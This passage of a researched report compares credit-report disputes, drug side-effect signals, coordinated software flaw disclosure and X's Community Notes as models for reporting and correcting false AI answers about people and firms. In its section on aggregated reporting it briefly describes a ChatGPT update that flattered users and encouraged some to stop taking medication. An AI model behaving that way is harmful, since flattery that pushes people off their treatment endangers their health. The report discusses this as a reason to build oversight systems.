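The rule on unverifiable entries puts the burden of proof on the credit bureau. ChatGPT falsely described Arve Hjalmar Holmen as a murderer. If a bureau had reported such a conviction, it would have to verify the conviction or delete it, and Holmen wouldn't have to prove his innocence.

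### How many reports are wrong

For a study completed in 2012, the FTC had researchers recruit 1,001 people who matched the general public in demographics and credit scores. A trained associate helped each person check their reports, 2,968 in all, for errors that could affect their credit. The researchers encouraged anyone who found a possible error to file a dispute, then compared new reports with the old ones. They treated an error as confirmed if the bureau changed the report in response to the dispute.

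| Result | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed a possible error | 262 | 26% |
| Got at least one change | 206 | 21% |
| Had a different credit score afterwards | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | About 50 | 5% |

The last row matters most because those people had probably faced higher interest rates on loans as a result of someone else's mistake. But the study's test for an error was imperfect. A bureau may delete an accurate entry because the lender doesn't confirm it, or keep a false one because the lender does. Participants also decided what to dispute, and someone whose late payment is missing from the file has little reason to point it out, so the study probably missed many errors in participants' favor.

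Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC continues to press concerns about credit report accuracy in follow-up report* (2015) says that 179 participants had at least one dispute in which the bureau disagreed with them, which implies that only about a third of the 262 got everything they asked for. When researchers interviewed 121 of the 179 for the follow-up study, 37 accepted that the bureau had been right. The other 84 still believed that at least one disputed entry was wrong, and half of those planned to give up. Forty-nine of the 121 said they had never received notice that the entry would stay, though some may have forgotten it or thrown it away as junk mail.

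Successful corrections almost always lasted. The FTC found that negative information a bureau had removed later reappeared in only two cases, about 1 percent of the people whose reports had changed.

### Disputes in bulk

Credit-repair firms charge people to challenge negative entries, including accurate ones. If the lender can't confirm an entry by the deadline, the bureau has to delete it, even if the customer really did miss the payment. A firm can therefore dispute everything negative and hope that some entries go unverified. Ellman, of the Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), the bureaus' trade body, reports that a third to a half of all disputes come from such firms. This is the bureaus' own estimate, and it includes valid disputes, because people with real errors hire these firms too.

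Clyburn (2022), the congressman who chaired the House subcommittee, obtained figures from the bureaus. People disputed about 336 million entries between 2019 and 2021, and the bureaus left roughly half unchanged. The changed entries weren't all mistakes, because a bureau may "update" an entry just by adding a recent payment.

Bureaus don't have to investigate disputes that a third party sends without the person's authorisation. In those three years, they discarded at least 13.8 million submissions because they suspected that unauthorised third parties had sent them. As signs of this, Experian looked for similar ink, fonts and wording, Equifax for identical language from the same postcode, and TransUnion for several envelopes of the same size and colour.

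Letters from honest people who copy a template also show these signs. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, publishes template letters and has seen bureaus dismiss legitimate complaints that used them. CDIA (2023) even recommends templates to help consumers. *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), a review by the law firm Goodwin, notes that the CFPB has also raised the problem of people using ChatGPT to draft complaints when the bureaus' software rejects batches with shared phrases. A chatbot can word every letter differently, which may get honest complaints past the filter but can also help credit-repair firms submit dishonest ones in bulk.

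A dispute that passes the filter may still get very little attention. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) describes how Equifax handled about 765,000 disputes a month. For a typical dispute about a debt, Equifax sent the lender one or two numeric codes, sometimes a short description, and any documents the person had supplied. The lender replied with a two-digit code, and Equifax nearly always accepted it without review, even if the person's documents contradicted it. If someone disputed the same entry more than twice in 90 days without new information, Equifax presumed the later disputes were frivolous. It had no good way to tell whether the person was repeating the dispute because the first investigation had failed. Equifax agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

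TransUnion had 171 people responding to disputes about 38 million entries in 2021, according to ProPublica (2026). That is about 222,000 entries per person, or nearly 900 per working day, so software and lenders must have handled most of the disputed entries. TransUnion says it has since added staff but does not say how many.

ProPublica also describes Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant whose credit score fell by about 85 points because of her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan. The loan's account manager confirmed in a letter that she wasn't responsible for it. She sent the letter to TransUnion by certified mail, and the company replied by postcard that it didn't believe the dispute had come from her. In January 2026, she sued all three bureaus.

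### Complaints to the regulator

People who can't resolve a dispute with a bureau can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint and requires a response. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts 5.8 million complaints about credit and consumer reporting in 2025, 5.1 million of them about the three big bureaus. Fewer than 5.8 million people complained, because one person can complain about several companies at once. Companies closed 40 percent of the complaints with some relief, such as a corrected entry, and 51 percent with only an explanation. They gave the other 10 percent or so an administrative response, meaning they took no action, for instance because they suspected fraud.

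The rates behind the average differed widely between bureaus. ProPublica found that Experian had resolved nearly 20 percent of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 but less than 1 percent in 2025. TransUnion's rate roughly halved between the summer and October of 2025, while Equifax's did not fall similarly. ProPublica connects the declines to the Trump administration's cuts to the CFPB. The comparison with Equifax supports this, because that company had just signed its consent order and remained under supervision. But the order didn't specifically cover complaints sent through the CFPB, and the CFPB says the companies had used different definitions of relief. Some of the gap between bureaus may therefore come from how they label their responses.

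The bureaus argue that many complaints are illegitimate and that answering them takes staff away from people with real problems. Experian has argued that it shouldn't have to respond to individual CFPB complaints. The CFPB's current leadership largely accepts the bureaus' account of the problem. It blames the surge in complaints partly on credit-repair firms, social media influencers and AI tools, and now tells people to dispute an entry with the bureau before complaining to the CFPB.

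That requirement depends on the bureaus' records of earlier disputes, which often differ from what consumers report. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90 percent of complainants said they had already tried to fix the problem with the bureau. Equifax confirmed this for about 37 percent of complaints and TransUnion for about 30 percent, while Experian confirmed it at least as often as consumers reported it. Complainants may sometimes be wrong, but it is hard to see why those who complained about Experian would be so much more truthful than those who complained about the other two bureaus.

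Consumer advocates think the bureaus use bulk disputes as an excuse. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center told ProPublica that the bureaus "want to do as little as possible" and make an effort only because of lawsuits or regulators. Bulk disputes are a real burden, but they don't explain why a bureau would ignore a lender's letter that clears the customer. Clyburn suggested auditing a random sample of the submissions that the bureaus threw out. This would show how many honest disputes the filters reject, much as the back-checks in Gujarat showed how often pollution auditors were wrong.

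### What AI companies could copy

The credit dispute procedure applies to a "file", which the law defines as the information about a person that a bureau has recorded and retained. A chatbot keeps no such file, so there may be no single entry to correct and no known supplier to ask. People in Europe have a general right to have false data corrected, but elsewhere there is usually no deadline for handling a dispute.

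Some of the credit rules would still work without a stored record.

| Credit rule | Does it need a stored record? | Nearest version for AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free copy of the file | Yes | A large sample of answers about the person |
| Notice after a rejection | No | The landlord or employer discloses the AI answer |
| Deadline and reasons | No | The same rule |
| Dispute sent to the supplier | It needs a known source | A message to the owner of the cited page |
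| Deletion of unverifiable entries | Not necessarily | A filter on the claim until the company finds a source |
| Notice to past recipients | It needs saved answers | A message to users who received the claim |
| Limits on restoring an entry | Yes | New tests after each model update |

An AI company could ask its own chatbot about Holmen 300 times and send him the answers. At the query prices that Wen and colleagues estimated, this would cost between $2 and $10, and he would very probably see even a fairly rare false claim. The sample would not be a complete file, because a false claim might appear only in answers to some other question. But Holmen could learn much of what the chatbot says about him without paying a tracker or waiting for a stranger to tell him.

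Requiring notice after a rejection would help people who don't know there is anything to check. It would be hard to enforce, though. A bureau has a record of each report it sells, but an applicant can't see any trace of a landlord typing their name into a chatbot.

The rule on unverifiable claims works best for serious accusations. It would remove an invented murder accusation but keep the recall by Marlpit, the made-up bicycle firm, as long as the AI company could find a reliable record of it. It could also suppress a true but poorly documented complaint, such as one customer's account of a cracked frame. Sending the dispute to the source is less promising because, unlike a lender, a dealer who misstates Marlpit's guarantee has no legal duty to reply.

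The Act itself wouldn't help Marlpit, because it protects individuals. It might cover an AI service sold for screening tenants or job applicants, since it applies to businesses that regularly assemble information on people to sell reports for such purposes. In 2013, Mithal testified that the FTC had warned ten companies selling consumer information, and six websites that shared rental histories with landlords, that the Act might cover them. A general chatbot fits the definition poorly because its developer doesn't build it to supply such reports.

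If AI companies had to answer every dispute within 30 days, reputation firms would probably file disputes in bulk. Marlpit could dispute the recall every month, hoping that the AI company would eventually find it easier to stop mentioning the recall. The AI company would need to reject such disputes, but it shouldn't copy the bureaus' search for similar wording. Good error reports follow a standard form, so that search would reject the most useful ones first.

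## Drug side-effect reports, software flaw reports and Community Notes

Credit bureaus handle disputes one at a time, so anyone who files them in bulk can overwhelm the system. Drug regulators, software companies and the social network X also rely on reports from people who may be mistaken or have something to gain, but handle them differently. Regulators look for patterns across thousands of reports, software companies try to reproduce each flaw, and X shows a correction only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

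### Counting side effects

Drug trials are too small to find rare side effects. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has a 26 percent chance of including at least one case. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports after a drug goes on sale. *Data Mining at FDA*, by Duggirala, Tonning and colleagues, reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about two million reports a year from patients, health workers, manufacturers and others. By spring 2014, its drug database alone held more than seven million.

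Each of these reports is poor evidence on its own. The person reporting doesn't have to prove that the drug caused the reaction, and FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* warns that some reports lack the detail needed to judge whether it did. Many reactions go unreported, while publicity can cause a surge in reports. The database also doesn't show how many people took the drug without a reaction, so nobody can calculate the risk from it.

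Regulators get around the missing number by comparing reports with other reports. For a drug X and a reaction Y, they sort the whole database into four groups.

| | Reports of reaction Y | Reports of other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio is (a/(a+b)) / (c/(c+d)). It divides the share of drug X's reports that mention reaction Y by the same share for all other drugs. If the drug and the reaction are unrelated, the ratio should be about 1. A much higher ratio is a "signal", meaning a reason to investigate.

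Small numbers of reports can produce absurd ratios, because a single report of a very rare combination may be thousands of times more than expected. The FDA routinely uses a related method that pulls the score towards 1 when there are few reports. In an example from Duggirala and colleagues, it reduces a ratio of 10,000, based on one report, to almost 1.

The method has found real differences between drugs. For over 60 years, doctors had used propylthiouracil and methimazole interchangeably to treat children with Graves' disease, which makes the thyroid overactive. FDA scientists expected the strong signals of severe liver injury they found in reports about propylthiouracil, but were surprised not to find them in reports about methimazole. The comparison was unusually informative because doctors gave both drugs to the same kind of patient. Doctors now largely reserve propylthiouracil for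 women in the first three months of pregnancy.

After a signal appears, FDA staff read the individual reports, look for evidence in other databases and may commission studies of patients before the agency changes a label or recalls a product. Researchers outside the agency often publish signals without investigating them further. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, a review of published signals, found that nobody had verified the vast majority of them.

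More people can now run the calculation. In March 2026, the FDA launched a system that replaces seven databases and publishes reports in real time instead of every quarter, according to PharmTech (2026).

### The same ratio for complaints about AI

Suppose a regulator collected complaints about false AI answers and found the following.

| | Alleging an invented lawsuit | Other complaints | Total |
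|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| All other systems | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Invented lawsuits make up 20 percent of the complaints about System A and 5 percent of those about the other systems, a ratio of 4. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/40 − 1/200 + 1/50 − 1/1,000), or about 0.2, which gives a 95 percent interval of 2.7 to 5.9.

*Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* counts a result as a signal if the ratio is at least 2, the interval lies wholly above 1, there are at least three cases, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected by chance. System A easily meets all four criteria, with a chi-squared of about 54.

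The regulator would then have good reason to read the 40 complaints. They might share a cause, such as the confusion between companies that seems to have produced the false claims about Wolf River Electric.

But the ratio doesn't show that System A invents more lawsuits than its competitors. Suppose System A answered 100 million questions about businesses and the other systems together answered the same number. System A drew 40 complaints about invented lawsuits and the others drew 50, so System A drew slightly fewer per answer. Its ratio is high because it draws so few complaints about anything else.

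The ratio also can't reveal an error that all systems make equally often. If invented lawsuits made up a fifth of the complaints about every system, the ratio would be 1 for all of them. Few people would complain about flattering errors, so those would barely show up either.

Bulk complaints could distort the result too. If one reputation firm had sent 30 of the 40 complaints for a single client, removing them would leave 10 out of 170, and the ratio would fall from 4 to 1.2. A news story about Wolf River could also raise the ratio by prompting people to look for false lawsuits specifically in Google's answers.

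AI companies could tell a regulator how many answers their systems give, whereas drug regulators have no equivalent count of how often a drug is used. The regulator could then compare complaints per million answers. It still wouldn't know the error rate, because most people who read a false answer never find out that it is false.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system for AI, modeled partly on the American system for reporting vaccine side effects. People affected by an AI system would report bad experiences with it, an administrator would look for patterns, and certain patterns would trigger action. The administrator could be the AI company, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body.

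Their main example is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made it flatter users and encourage some to stop taking their medication. Users complained on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. But Dai and colleagues point out that the complaints worked because the failure was widespread and made for funny or shocking posts. A wrong battery guarantee from Marlpit, the made-up bicycle firm, would not be widespread or make for such posts. The researchers know of no system of the kind they propose in mainstream use for AI.

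Existing AI incident databases serve a different purpose. The AI Incident Database accepts public submissions, and the OECD's monitor gathers news reports from around the world. Both mostly record separate news events involving any AI system, so their totals depend heavily on what journalists cover. Wolf River's lawsuit is newsworthy, but if a hundred small installers each lost one customer to a false answer, those losses would probably not appear in either database.

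A government could require reports instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists what it would have to decide first: which events count, what information to collect, who must report and who may, and who receives the results. For false claims about businesses, deciding which events count would be hardest, because a rule that covered every wrong opening time would produce so many reports that serious errors, such as invented lawsuits, would be hard to find.

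### How researchers report software flaws

If someone finds a security flaw in a program and publishes it immediately, criminals can use it before the company has a fix. But if she tells only the company, the company may do nothing.

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between the two. The researcher tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the flaw and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in many companies' software, normally allows 90 days. The deadline gives the company a reason to act even if it would rather ignore the report. When a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all.

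Three other practices support the system.

- Public identifiers. Each known flaw can get a number in a public list called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that everyone can tell whether they are discussing the same flaw and whether a given product still has it.
- Bounties. Many companies pay for valid reports.
- Safe harbour. A company promises not to sue or ban researchers who follow its rules.

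Bounty hunters report software flaws for money, but that does little damage because the company can test whether the attack works. An AI company could check a report about Marlpit's guarantee almost as easily, by asking the question 20 times and reading the warranty terms. It couldn't check a complaint that an answer was unfair in the same way.

The case for secrecy is weaker for most false answers than for security flaws. Criminals gain nothing from learning that ChatGPT misstates a bicycle's guarantee, and shoppers would benefit from a warning. Secrecy makes more sense when a report describes a method of planting false pages, which others could copy, or a false claim that someone committed a crime, which publicity would spread.

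### Extending flaw reports to AI

In 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors, proposed adapting these practices to general-purpose AI systems. According to the Knight Institute's *Responsible AI Regulation Supporting Independent Researchers*, the paper asks AI companies to protect outside researchers, accept standard reports and help build ways to share them. Sharing matters because a flaw in one model often exists in others. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies and stood to benefit, backed the proposal.

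A safe harbour could also protect commercial trackers that collect answers automatically from the consumer apps.

A year later, adoption was patchy. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security organisations and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. The number of questions ranged from 7 on one OpenAI form to 53 on a form from MITRE, a non-profit that works on security. Most forms asked for the model's name but not for details engineers need to reproduce a fault, such as the model's version or whether the person had used the website or the API. The researchers found little evidence that AI companies published the reports or shared them with competitors.

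Their own solution is FLARE-AI, a free online form that works for any general-purpose AI system. It has six required questions and shows others only when they are relevant. It produces a report that software can read, and the person filing it chooses which companies, security organisations and databases receive it. If four answer engines claimed that Marlpit was bankrupt, Marlpit could describe the problem once instead of filling in four forms.

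That is still mostly a plan. FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had advised on the design, but that doesn't commit the companies to act on the reports. FLARE-AI also lacks the repair deadline that puts pressure on companies in coordinated disclosure.

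### Whether a false claim about one firm is a flaw

Whether a false answer counts as a flaw depends on the definition. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. An AI company could argue that false answers are expected, since it warns users about them. Longpre and colleagues use a broader definition, which covers conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. An invented lawsuit would clearly meet this definition, but a wrong guarantee would meet it only if the company has an implied policy of getting such facts right.

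OpenAI's rules are narrower. It can issue CVE numbers for security flaws in its own products, but it excludes invented answers and other problems with what its models say, which it directs people to report through separate channels. In March 2026 it opened a bounty programme for safety problems. *Safety Bug Bounty* says that flaws outside its listed categories may qualify case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy. Marlpit's guarantee would be a weak candidate, much weaker than a flaw that let anyone plant a fake bank phone number in ChatGPT's answers.

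It makes sense to treat a false claim as a symptom of an underlying flaw. When a program crashes, engineers look for the faulty code, and fixing it protects everyone who uses the program. Google's errors about Wolf River and the two Munich publishers apparently both came from confusing one company with another. A report documenting both cases and a dozen similar ones would describe a flaw that Google could work on.

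A tracker with hundreds of clients could compile such a report, but it would need an incentive. Software companies get many of their reports from researchers who look for flaws to earn money or build a reputation. Nobody offers a similar reward for finding the common cause of 40 false answers about 40 different firms.

### How Community Notes chooses what to show

X, formerly Twitter, lets volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and X shows it to everyone under the post only if it scores well enough. The scoring method favors notes supported by people who usually disagree with each other, because an ordinary vote would let the larger political camp decide.

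Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the project's original name, describe how it works. The model predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is how lenient this particular rater is.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.
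- i_n is the helpfulness that remains once the other terms have explained what they can. This is the note's score.

The model infers people's viewpoints from how similarly they have rated the same notes, without any labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. The fitting procedure penalizes large values, and the penalty on i_n is five times as heavy as the one on viewpoints, so the model attributes support to shared viewpoints wherever it can.

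As a simplified example, suppose μ and i_u add up to 0.2 for every rater, each rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1, and the model fits the average ratings exactly.

| Ratings | Average from each side | Note's viewpoint (f_n) | Note's score (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides fairly like the note | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One side loves it, the other hates it | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Only one side rates it, and loves it | 0.9 and none | 0.58 | 0.12 |

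In the 2022 version, a note needed a score of at least 0.40 to appear. Notes that scored −0.08 or less counted as unhelpful, and those in between needed more ratings. Only the first note would appear, although the third has the highest average rating and would win a simple vote.

The 2022 version also ignored raters who too often disagreed with the eventual result. This keeps out careless and dishonest raters, but it can exclude raters who were right when most others were wrong.

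### Accuracy, speed and coverage

Published notes seem to be accurate, at least on one subject. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found 97 percent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. Vaccines have a large scientific literature for notes to cite, so the figure may not hold for a dispute about a bicycle firm. The scoring also measures agreement rather than accuracy, so a note can score well when people on both sides share a mistake.

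The notes change what people believe and share. In a survey experiment by Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, people who saw a note were about 26 percent less likely to agree with the misleading claim. In a test on the live site, people who saw notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or repost the tweets.

Most notes never appear, though. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* analysed about 424,000 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X showed 8.9 percent of those written by people, and 79.5 percent were still waiting for enough ratings or agreement. On politics, X showed only 5.7 percent. Of the notes that got a verdict, half waited more than about six hours and a tenth waited about 45 hours or longer, by which time many people had already seen the post.

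Some of the missing notes are bad, but not all. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested the method on simulated raters and found that it suppressed a substantial share of helpful notes. A system that requires agreement among raters will make few false accusations, but it will also leave many falsehoods uncorrected.

### Notes written by AI

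In September 2025, X began accepting notes from AI programs, including those run by outside developers. By May 2026, eight AI accounts were writing half of all the notes shown, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. The account that writes the most notes belongs to the team that runs Community Notes. Miller and colleagues, who are on that team, report that in June this account wrote 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of those shown. The number of notes shown each day rose by 86 percent in about a year.

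People still do all the rating. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this arrangement, in which both people and AI write notes but only people decide which ones appear. X has since let people and AI work on the same note. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a feature from February 2026 in which X's chatbot, Grok, drafts a note and volunteers suggest improvements.

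X limits how many notes each AI program can submit, based on the program's record. A new program must pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes. After that, its daily allowance depends mainly on the share of its notes that raters find helpful minus the share they reject. A program with a net share of 10 percent can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20 percent can submit 500. An AI company could apply the same rule to reputation firms. A firm whose complaints usually proved correct could file more, and a firm that kept disputing Marlpit's genuine battery recall would soon lose most of its allowance.

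It is less clear whether AI writes better notes. R Street Institute found that X showed 18.0 percent of AI notes, about twice the rate for people. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test of one AI writer, found the opposite. X showed 13 percent of the AI's notes and 18 percent of human notes. The AI notes in that test came later, so they collected fewer ratings. But raters rejected 1.1 percent of them and 4.1 percent of the human notes. AI programs choose which posts to write about, so a higher success rate may partly reflect easier posts.

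The most common fault of AI notes is correcting posts that don't need it. In R Street Institute's data, about half of the unhelpful ratings for AI notes included the complaint that the note wasn't needed. Some notes were factually right but corrected a joke.

Miller and colleagues report that 42 percent of the posts with a visible note had no note proposed by a person, and take this as a sign that people were satisfied with the AI's version. People may also have stopped proposing notes because the AI usually proposed one first. R Street Institute's figures are somewhat reassuring because the number of human notes stayed fairly steady until March 2026, but AI output has grown a great deal since then.

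The change matters for distributed oversight because X's own team now writes about half of the visible notes and also runs the scoring. The scoring code and ratings are public, so outsiders can check whether notes qualified fairly to be shown, but they can't as easily check which misleading posts the AI writer did not write notes for.

The method would be hard to apply to AI answers about businesses. A note on X normally needs about ten ratings, and thousands of people see the same post, but a chatbot gives each answer to one person. The raters who usually disagree would also be different, since they would be competing businesses. If Marlpit and its competitors all accepted a correction to the battery guarantee, the correction would probably be right. But they could also agree on a falsehood that suits the whole trade.

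### The three systems beside commercial audits

The five questions about oversight get quite different answers for each system.

| | Drug side-effect reports | Software flaw reports | Community Notes | Commercial AI audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any drug on sale, if somebody reports a reaction | Products that researchers choose to test | Posts that volunteers or AI writers pick out | Mostly firms that pay |
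| Detection | Unusual clusters of reports, but not the size of the risk | Flaws that others can reproduce | Misleading posts, if opposing raters agree on the note | Mostly low visibility and harmful errors; often misses rare or flattering ones |
| Independence | Reporters may be biased, but the regulator investigates | Researchers may want money, but the company can test the flaw | Opposing raters limit each other's bias; X's team runs the scoring and writes many notes | The client pays and usually supplies the reference answers |
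| Reporting | To the regulator, which publishes the reports | To the company first, then usually to the public | To everyone who sees the post | To the client |
| Correction | A new label, a restriction or a recall | A repair for all users of the product | A note under the post, which stays up | Usually new or edited web pages; the AI system may not change |
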